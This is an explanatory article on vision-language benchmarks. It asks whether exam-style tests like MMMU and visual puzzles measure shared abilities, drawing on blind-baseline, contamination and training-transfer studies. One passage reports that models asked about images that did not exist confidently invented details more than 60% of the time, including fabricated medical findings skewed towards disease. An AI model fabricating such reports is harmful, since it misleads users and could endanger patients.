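These changes lowered every score but barely affected the models' order. Across the 22 models in the study, the rank correlation between MMMU and the ten-option version is 0.99, and no model moved by more than two places. The rank correlation with the screenshot version is 0.91. VILA-1.5-40B moved the most in that version, falling nine places as its score dropped almost to the level of guessing.

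### Current models without the images

MMMU-Pro filtered out questions that text-only models could answer in 2024, but Yue and colleagues acknowledge that subtle shortcuts may remain. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models the 1,730 filtered questions without the images, and didn't tell the models that they were missing. They describe their version as having four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

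| Model | No image | With image | With image, on the 428 questions no model answered blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |

The last column comes from a cleaning method that removes every question that at least one of the three models answered correctly without the image. It removed 75% of the test, but three models guessing at random would have removed about 58% (1 − 0.75³). All three models scored at least 67% on the remaining questions with the image, so they clearly do use the pictures.

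Cleaning reversed the order of two models. GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points on the full test but trailed it by about 1 point on the cleaned one. The published figures imply that GPT-5.1 scored 79% on the removed questions and Gemini 68%, so GPT-5.1's whole lead came from questions that some model had answered without the picture. Text-answerable questions can therefore affect a ranking, though the removed group also includes many questions that were answered correctly by luck.

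Asadi and colleagues found two hints that models use more than ordinary knowledge. Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking it to guess lowered its score in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects. The instruction may have stopped it from using patterns in how the questions are written, or reduced the effort it put into answering. Mentioning a benchmark's name in the prompt also raised scores significantly, which is what contamination would produce.

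Such patterns can be very informative about the correct answers. The same team trained a small text-only model on about 573,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. It outscored radiologists by more than 10% on a held-out test. The underlying language model was released a year before the questions, so it is unlikely to have memorised them during its original training.

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 51.2% on MMMU from the text alone. The team then filtered 18 benchmarks, removing questions that these models could usually answer without the image, questions that nearly all models got right with it, and faulty questions. After filtering, 15.7% of MMMU remained, compared with 96.0% of ZeroBench.

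After filtering, the average score fell from 72.9% to 40.3% on the expert-knowledge questions, but only from 31.1% to 22.5% on the visual-logic questions. Part of that difference is automatic, because removing easy questions lowers a high average more than a low one. The overall rankings of 27 models before and after filtering were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

A blind baseline also misses cases where a model needs only a little information from the picture. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on everyday images. Without any image, the models scored at about chance. But on a test of whether a given object is present, discarding three quarters of the image data lowered two of the models' scores by only about 3 points. When the team covered the object and its immediate surroundings with a black box, Qwen3-VL-8B still reported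 the object in 84% of cases, down from 99%. The rest of the scene apparently suggested the object, as a baseball field suggests a glove. Few puzzles can be solved this way, because their answers usually depend on exact details.

### Puzzles can have shortcuts too

Some knowledge-light tests almost require the picture. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, a model without images passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four on all three. In one task, the model had to say whether a rowing boat passed in front of or behind another boat. It was right once and wrong twice, which is consistent with guessing between two answers. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that six open models scored 1.5% to 9.4% without images, and that phrasing the questions in different ways made little difference.

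Scores on other benchmarks may depend less on the images. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images lowered scores on some tasks by up to 60 points but barely changed them on three others. Gemma-4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task about volume whose options had a fixed layout. *DatBench* (2026) lists multiple-choice formats and questions solvable without vision among the common faults that inflate scores. The deductive puzzles in VisualPuzzles may have a similar problem, since even a model with half a billion parameters did clearly better than chance on them.

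### What a high blind baseline does to prediction

An MMMU score has two parts, the blind score and whatever the model gains by looking. Suppose that puzzle scores rise exactly in line with the gain from looking, and that the two parts vary equally from model to model. If the correlation between the two parts is $\rho$, the correlation between MMMU and puzzle scores is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

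$r$ is 0.71 if the parts are uncorrelated and 0.95 if their correlation is 0.8. It would be exactly 1 if every model had the same blind score, however high. A high blind baseline therefore weakens prediction only if blind scores differ between models for reasons unrelated to solving puzzles.

A model that had memorised MMMU questions because they happened to be in its training data would score higher on MMMU without solving puzzles any better. Better reasoning would improve both, because it helps with and without pictures. Ruling out answers about the bacteriophage takes a short chain of deductions, much like working out when team D plays team F.

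The published 2024 scores include ten models tested on MMMU without the images. Their scores on that test have a correlation of about 0.6 with their scores on MMStar's logical-reasoning questions, which they answered with images. So MMMU scores seem to predict visual reasoning to some extent even when the models can't see the pictures. With only ten models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9.

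The MMGist scores provide a better test. If text shortcuts explained the link between knowledge-heavy tests and puzzles, removing questions that can be answered from text alone should weaken it. But on the filtered questions, expert-knowledge and visual-logic scores still correlate at 0.91 across the 27 models and 0.79 across the ten closed ones. Shortcuts are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, although the filter kept questions that the text-only models answered correctly up to half the time, and general differences in quality between models would also produce a high correlation.

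Individual models can deviate widely from the pattern. GPT-5 scored 60.9% on the knowledge questions and 25.8% on visual logic, while Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, scored 32.7% and 26.4%.

### Expert work needs knowledge

A test of expert work can reasonably require knowledge. Yue and colleagues designed MMMU to measure expert-level perception and reasoning grounded in subject knowledge. A radiologist with good eyesight and logic still couldn't read an X-ray without knowing anatomy, and neither could a model. For someone choosing a model to read circuit diagrams or medical scans, MMMU may well be a more valid test than paper-folding puzzles.

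In the filtered MMGist scores, large open models came within 4 points of closed ones on spatial questions and on reading diagrams and text, but trailed by 16.5 points on expert knowledge and 10 on medicine. A buyer who looked only at the knowledge-light categories would miss these larger gaps.

This defence covers only questions that require both the knowledge and the picture. A model that names the most likely diagnosis from the patient's description may answer a benchmark question correctly but misdiagnose a patient whose scan looks unusual. Asadi and colleagues also asked models about images that didn't exist. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time, and their invented medical findings were skewed towards disease. If a scan failed to upload, a doctor might receive a plausible but invented report.

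### Do the two kinds of test leave different traces inside a model?

Researchers can also test whether knowledge and reasoning are separate in models by looking at the models' internal activity. In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) recorded the numbers that models compute at each layer just before they answer. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether a question came from a knowledge task or a reasoning task, and tested it only on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

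With 16 text-only exam subjects, the probes scored 0.78 to 0.81, where chance is 0.5. But a similar classifier that used only the words of the question scored 0.755, and the advantage of using the model's internals was not statistically significant. The probes may mostly have picked up on vocabulary, such as medical terms in one group and equations in the other.

A supplementary analysis used three vision language models and ten benchmarks, five of which, including MMMU, were in the knowledge group. Probe scores were higher, at 0.86 to 0.90, but none was significant at the study's threshold of 0.01.

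That threshold was very hard to pass. The study compared the real grouping of the ten benchmarks with every other way of dividing them into two groups of five. There are 126 ways in all, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or 0.008, and the real grouping could pass only by beating all the others. For two of the three models, only one other grouping did as well, which gives a p-value of 0.016. The lack of significance is therefore very weak evidence of no difference.

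The high probe scores aren't good evidence of a difference either. All five benchmarks in the comparison group use images, but only three in the knowledge group do, and a classifier given only the words scored about 0.80. Adjusting for features such as prompt length, answer format and whether a task had images lowered the probe scores to between 0.21 and 0.54.

The comparison group also contained no puzzles. Its benchmarks test whether models can recognise objects and read text in images, so even a clear result would not have shown whether models handle MMMU questions and puzzles differently.

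## Does training on one kind of task improve the other?

Training on games or puzzles usually raises scores on knowledge-heavy tests, but often by only a few points, and some of the gain may come from better-formatted answers. Well-controlled experiments on whether knowledge-heavy training improves puzzle scores are harder to find. The results so far fit a partly shared ability better than two entirely separate ones.

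A training experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it compares a model with an earlier version of itself, so the model's size, developer and original training data stay the same. Training on puzzles should also raise exam scores if one ability underlies both kinds of test, and leave them unchanged if the two kinds of score rise together only because developers have worked on both skills.

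Exam scores after training on puzzles would not be conclusive evidence, on their own, of whether the two tasks rely on a shared ability. Even if they do, the scores would stay flat if the model learned tricks that work only on the training puzzles. The scores might also rise just because the model learned to state its answers more clearly, which would help on every test.

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes several responses to each question, and a program gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight responses are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right response counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25 (some methods also rescale these numbers). Supervised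 fine-tuning, the main alternative, trains the model to reproduce existing responses.

### Learning mathematics from Snake

In the best-known experiment, Xie, Ma and colleagues (*Play to Generalize*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two simple games, using 36,000 examples of each. In Snake, the model sees a ten-by-ten board with two snakes and some apples, and has to name the best next move and the moves that would kill its snake. In Rotation, it sees two views of an object and has to decide whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

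| Test | Before training | Snake | Rotation | Both games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 68.0 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| MMMU | 54.3 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 58.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | 37.0 | 36.6 | 37.7 | 37.4 |

The MathVista score rose after training on either game. The evidence for a gain on MMMU is much weaker. On the 900 MMMU questions used, the gain of 3.7 points is about 33 extra correct answers, and a difference like this typically varies by around 2 points by chance. The score on MMMU-Pro, the version with fewer shortcuts, hardly changed, although a real improvement at expert questions should have raised both scores.

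The team also varied the Snake training to find out what produced the gains. In the next table, "mathematics" is the average of MathVista and two similar tests, and "blocks" is the average of two tests with arithmetic questions about scenes of simple 3D objects.

| Training on Snake | Mathematics | Blocks | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| Full method | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
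| Random moves labelled as correct | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| Board described in text, no picture | 48.5 | 80.1 | 50.3 |
| No reasoning hints in the prompt | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |

The random-label version is the most useful control. It still asked for answers in the same format, but the model gained nothing in mathematics and very little on blocks. So for this game, practice at formatting can't explain most of the improvement. (The table doesn't cover MMMU, so the control can't settle the doubt there.)

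Most of the gain on blocks also appeared when the model was never shown the board, so better visual perception can't be the main cause.

The hints weaken the claim that games alone teach mathematics. GPT-4o wrote them, and they include an instruction to find the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances (the number of steps along the grid). Without the hints, training on Snake improves mathematics scores by 0.3 points instead of 1.7. The Rotation prompts include rotation matrices and polar coordinates, so the model was practising some mathematics within the game, although Xie and colleagues describe it as having seen no equations during this training.

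With enough attempts at each problem on a visual mathematics test, the untrained model solved more problems than the game-trained one. Training seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, rather than enabling it to solve new ones.

### Puzzle practice helps exams about as much as other puzzles

Games are only loosely related to the puzzles in VisualPuzzles, but Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on much more similar puzzles in *VisualSphinx*. They took 4,000 visual logic questions from China's civil service exam, turned the usable ones into written rules, and had language models vary the rules and write programs to draw new puzzles. In each puzzle, four pictures follow a rule and the solver picks the fifth. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 10,000 of these puzzles. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.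 The fine-tuning column shows results after training on a larger model's correct solutions.

| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New VisualSphinx puzzles | 29.3 | 55.9 | 49.5 |
| VisuLogic | 24.4 | 26.5 | not tested |
| RAVEN (matrix puzzles) | 20.0 | 25.9 | not tested |
| MathVista | 60.0 | 65.3 | 57.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | 50.5 | 53.0 | 46.0 |

Training on one set of puzzles improved scores on other puzzles about as much as it improved scores on exam questions. The puzzle scores rose by 2.1 points on VisuLogic and 5.9 on RAVEN, and the exam scores rose by 2.6 on MMMU-Pro and 5.3 on MathVista. If puzzles required a separate ability, the gains on puzzles should have been larger than those on exam questions. However, VisuLogic is a poor test of this because even the trained model scored close to chance there.

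The 27-point gain on new puzzles of the same type is far larger than any of these, so most of what the model learned was specific to puzzles from this generator. The fine-tuned model is an even clearer case, because it gained 20 points on those puzzles but lost more than 4 on the MMMU-Pro exam. Fine-tuning on Snake similarly lowered mathematics scores, so whether practice transfers depends on the training method as well as the tasks.

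*LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), a text-only study, found that transfer varied even between puzzles. Training on several puzzle types together worked better for sudoku, but training on one type at a time worked better for magic squares.

### Six versions of one model

These studies are hard to compare because each tested its models differently. *Trace* (Alam, 2026) put several released versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B through the same tests, three times each. One is the paper's own model, trained on 64,000 generated examples of 1,000 tasks. Another, from *Code2Logic* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2025), was trained on questions made from the code of games. A third, from *SPHINX* (Alam, Chae and colleagues, 2025), was trained on 25 kinds of generated task, including symmetry, sequences and charts. PC-GRPO was also trained on synthetic data, while Vero was trained on 600,000 questions from 59 existing datasets.

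| Further training | MathVista | MMMU-Pro (screenshots) | VisualPuzzles | PuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 35.7 | 31.1 | 44.6 |
| Game-RL (*Code2Logic*) | 69.9 | 36.1 | 29.4 | 40.1 |
| SPHINX | 71.0 | 37.6 | 33.2 | 48.6 |
| PC-GRPO | 70.8 | 36.9 | 33.1 | 47.9 |
| Trace | 73.4 | 39.4 | 34.0 | 50.0 |
| Vero | 76.8 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 49.2 |

Game training lowered both puzzle scores and slightly raised the two knowledge-heavy ones. The drop on PuzzleVQA is about three times the largest variation between repeated tests, so random variation in the model's answers probably doesn't explain it. Training on one knowledge-light task can evidently harm performance on another.

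The other four versions improved on all four tests. Across the six rows, VisualPuzzles scores correlate at 0.88 with MMMU-Pro scores and at 0.90 with MathVista scores. The margin of error is wide with only six cases, but all six started as the same model, so differences in size or original training can't explain these correlations the way they might in a comparison of 27 different models.

Differences in the breadth of training could explain the results, since the two versions with the highest averages had the most varied training. Only 60 of Trace's 1,000 tasks are in the puzzle category. Another 180 involve charts, 170 geometry and 50 physics, and most of the geometry and physics tasks require a formula. So the gain on MathVista from training on Trace may come from practice at mathematics, and the gain on VisualPuzzles from practice at puzzles.

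Puzzle-based training had more mixed results in *PuzzleCraft* (2025). Its models performed about as well overall as models trained on large curated datasets, but they did worse mainly on mathematics and better on tests that depend on looking closely. This suggests that puzzles and mathematics problems train partly different skills.

### From mathematics and expert questions to puzzles

Vero has the largest gain on VisualPuzzles in the table, at 5.9 points. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained the model on equal amounts of six kinds of task, including science and mathematics, charts, and questions that need outside knowledge. The gain could be transfer from these knowledge-heavy tasks, but it could also come from the spatial tasks, which include questions about games. Nobody can tell from the final score which part of the mixture helped.

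In the team's own experiments, training on a single category didn't reliably improve the others, which suggests that no one category produced the result alone. The training also changed how the models reasoned. Science and mathematics questions led to more backtracking, while questions about locating objects led to a more direct visual search.

Sarch and colleagues also trained a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, without the knowledge category. Its average gain on knowledge tests barely changed, from 1.8 points to 1.9, while its gain on charts and documents fell from 8.6 points to 6.4. The knowledge questions apparently taught the model few facts, which makes sense because this kind of training can only reinforce answers the model already produces sometimes.

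MM-Eureka, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other researchers trained on mathematics, provides cleaner evidence. In tests by Xie and colleagues, it scored 79.3%, up from 54.9%, on the knowledge-light blocks questions, which need only counting and simple arithmetic. Training on the two games produced almost the same score, 81.7%. Since such different training had similar effects, the cause is probably something general, such as working through a problem in steps. Transfer can also fail between two knowledge-heavy tests, since MM-Eureka's MathVista score rose by 5 points while its MMMU-Pro score stayed at about 37%.

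Two other studies report gains, but neither isolates this direction of transfer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that adding geometry problems to the training data raised accuracy on most other visual tests, especially those with mathematical content. In *Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025), training on data without mathematics questions improved scores on both MATH-Vision and VisuLogic. Better exam performance doesn't necessarily carry over to puzzles, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode raised its MMMU score but not its VisualPuzzles score.

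None of these studies trains a model on exam questions alone and then evaluates it on VisualPuzzles or VisuLogic, which would be a direct test.

### Which part of the skill does training improve?

When scores on two tests rise together, the shared part could be seeing, reasoning or combining the two. Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, built the MathLens benchmark to separate these. It has 926 geometry problems. Each one starts as a list of exact facts, such as "angle DFB is 65 degrees", from which the team produced several matching tests:

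- For perception, the model sees the diagram and answers a two-option question about each fact, such as which of two angles measures 50 degrees.
- For reasoning, it gets all the facts in words, with no diagram, and solves the problem.
- In the full task, it has to solve the problem from the diagram.

If a model passes the first two tests but fails the full task, the error counts as a failure to combine seeing and reasoning. The next table compares several models built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

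| Model and training | Solved from text | Solved from diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no further training | 38.9 | 33.2 |
| VL-Rethinker, reinforcement learning with images | 41.1 | 35.7 |
| Vision-R1, fine-tuning with images | 35.2 | 26.8 |
| Vision-R1, then reinforcement learning | 48.6 | 36.0 |
| OVR, fine-tuning on text only | 66.2 | 38.7 |
| OVR, then reinforcement learning | 70.4 | 43.7 |

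Fine-tuning OVR on text raised its score by 27 points when the problem was in words but by less than 6 when the model had to use the diagram. Better reasoning alone therefore helped only a little with pictures. Reinforcement learning with images then added 5 points on diagrams and 4 on text.

Chung and colleagues found that, across the models, reinforcement learning mainly improved perception, with reasoning improving alongside it. Fine-tuning with images made models worse at the full task and more likely to change their answers when the team flipped a diagram or added irrelevant lines. Perception improved unevenly. OVR's accuracy at recognising parallel lines rose from 49.0% to 79.8% after training on text, but its accuracy at spotting equal lengths stayed at 57.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

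Oddly, training without images can improve perception. Chung and colleagues suggest that the models learned to double-check what they had seen. They counted phrases such as "Wait" in the responses and found more of them on questions that a model had previously got wrong and now got right. But those questions are also harder, and harder questions may prompt more checking whether or not it helps.

Errors in combining perception and reasoning fell least, and became a larger share of the remaining errors as those two skills improved. This is partly because an error counts as a failure to combine them only if the model passes the perception and reasoning tests. On two-option questions, a model that misreads one fact will also pass by luck half the time, and its later mistake would then look like a failure to combine the skills.

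The main limitation is that the models differ in their training data and settings as well as in the type of training. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the differences to the type of training alone. The benchmark also covers only geometry. On a smaller set of 107 other problems, including some from MMMU-Pro, the changes were again mostly in perception, but the gains were less stable.

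Other studies only partly support this. In *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), adding perception exercises to reasoning training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's MathVista score from 73.8% to 75.9%, so better perception helps on that test. But *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that average scores on four visual reasoning benchmarks rose at each stage of training, while separate measures of vision and reasoning did not rise steadily. A higher benchmark score may therefore not mean either skill has improved.

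### Could the gains come from something else?

Formatting is the most serious alternative explanation. Suppose a model solves 60% of the questions on a test, but the scoring program can read only 90% of its answers, so it scores 54%. If training makes every answer readable, the score rises by 6 points with no gain in ability, whatever the subject of the test.

Some published scores suggest problems of this kind. Feng and colleagues report that puzzle training raised the smaller Qwen2.5-VL model's MathVista score from 33.6% to 47.6%, but Alam measured the same model at 58.1% before any further training. The prompt, image size or scoring program must have lowered the model's score in the first study by many points, and training may only have recovered some of them. The larger model's results show a milder version of this problem. It scored 65.3% after puzzle training, below the roughly 68%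 that three other studies report for it without training.

Feng and colleagues gave no separate reward for formatting, but that doesn't rule out the explanation. A correct answer that the program can't read presumably gets no reward, so training still favours readable answers.

Formatting can also distort comparisons between models. MM-Eureka scored 53.1% on one geometry test and 3.8% on another. A model trained on mathematics is unlikely to be that bad at geometry, so the scoring program probably failed to parse most of its answers. Xie and colleagues' claim that their game-trained model beat MM-Eureka by 28.7 points on geometry rests largely on the 3.8% score.

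Longer responses are a weaker explanation, at least for Trace. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model's average response grew only from 211 to 237 tokens (words or pieces of words), while its average score on 24 outside tests rose by 4.1 points. The 3-billion-parameter model's responses grew from 198 to 308 tokens, but its score rose by 3.5 points. Xie and colleagues treat longer responses as a sign of better thinking, but their results can't confirm this, because writing out more steps might help regardless of what the model practised.

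Training and test questions may also overlap. VisualSphinx and VisualPuzzles both draw on China's civil service exam, so a model trained on VisualSphinx may recognise types of rule in VisualPuzzles. The generated charts and geometry diagrams in Trace resemble those in some of MathVista's questions.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A decisive experiment would train one copy of a model on puzzles and another on exam questions. Both copies would need the same number of examples, the same answer format and the same limit on response length. The puzzles and questions should also be equally hard for the starting model, because it learns nothing from those it always or never gets right. A third copy would train on the same material with random rewards, to measure the effect of formatting and practice alone. All three would then answer new exam questions and puzzles from sources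 not used in training.

The gains in this example are invented:

| Training | Gain on exam questions | Gain on puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 8 points | 5 points |
| Puzzles | 5 points | 8 points |
| Random rewards | 2 points | 2 points |

After subtracting the 2 points that training adds even with random rewards, each kind of training adds 6 points on its own test and 3 on the other. Half of the improvement carries over, which would be good evidence of a partly shared ability. If the abilities were separate, the gain on the other test would be about 2 points before the subtraction.

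The team would have to repeat each training run several times. Alam trained each model once, as did Feng and colleagues, so nobody knows how much their gains would vary between runs. Larger and newer models need testing too, since nearly all of this evidence comes from versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

Another copy of the model could learn specialist facts from text alone, with no problems to solve. If its MMMU score rose and its puzzle score didn't, that would show directly that a developer can improve the first without the second.
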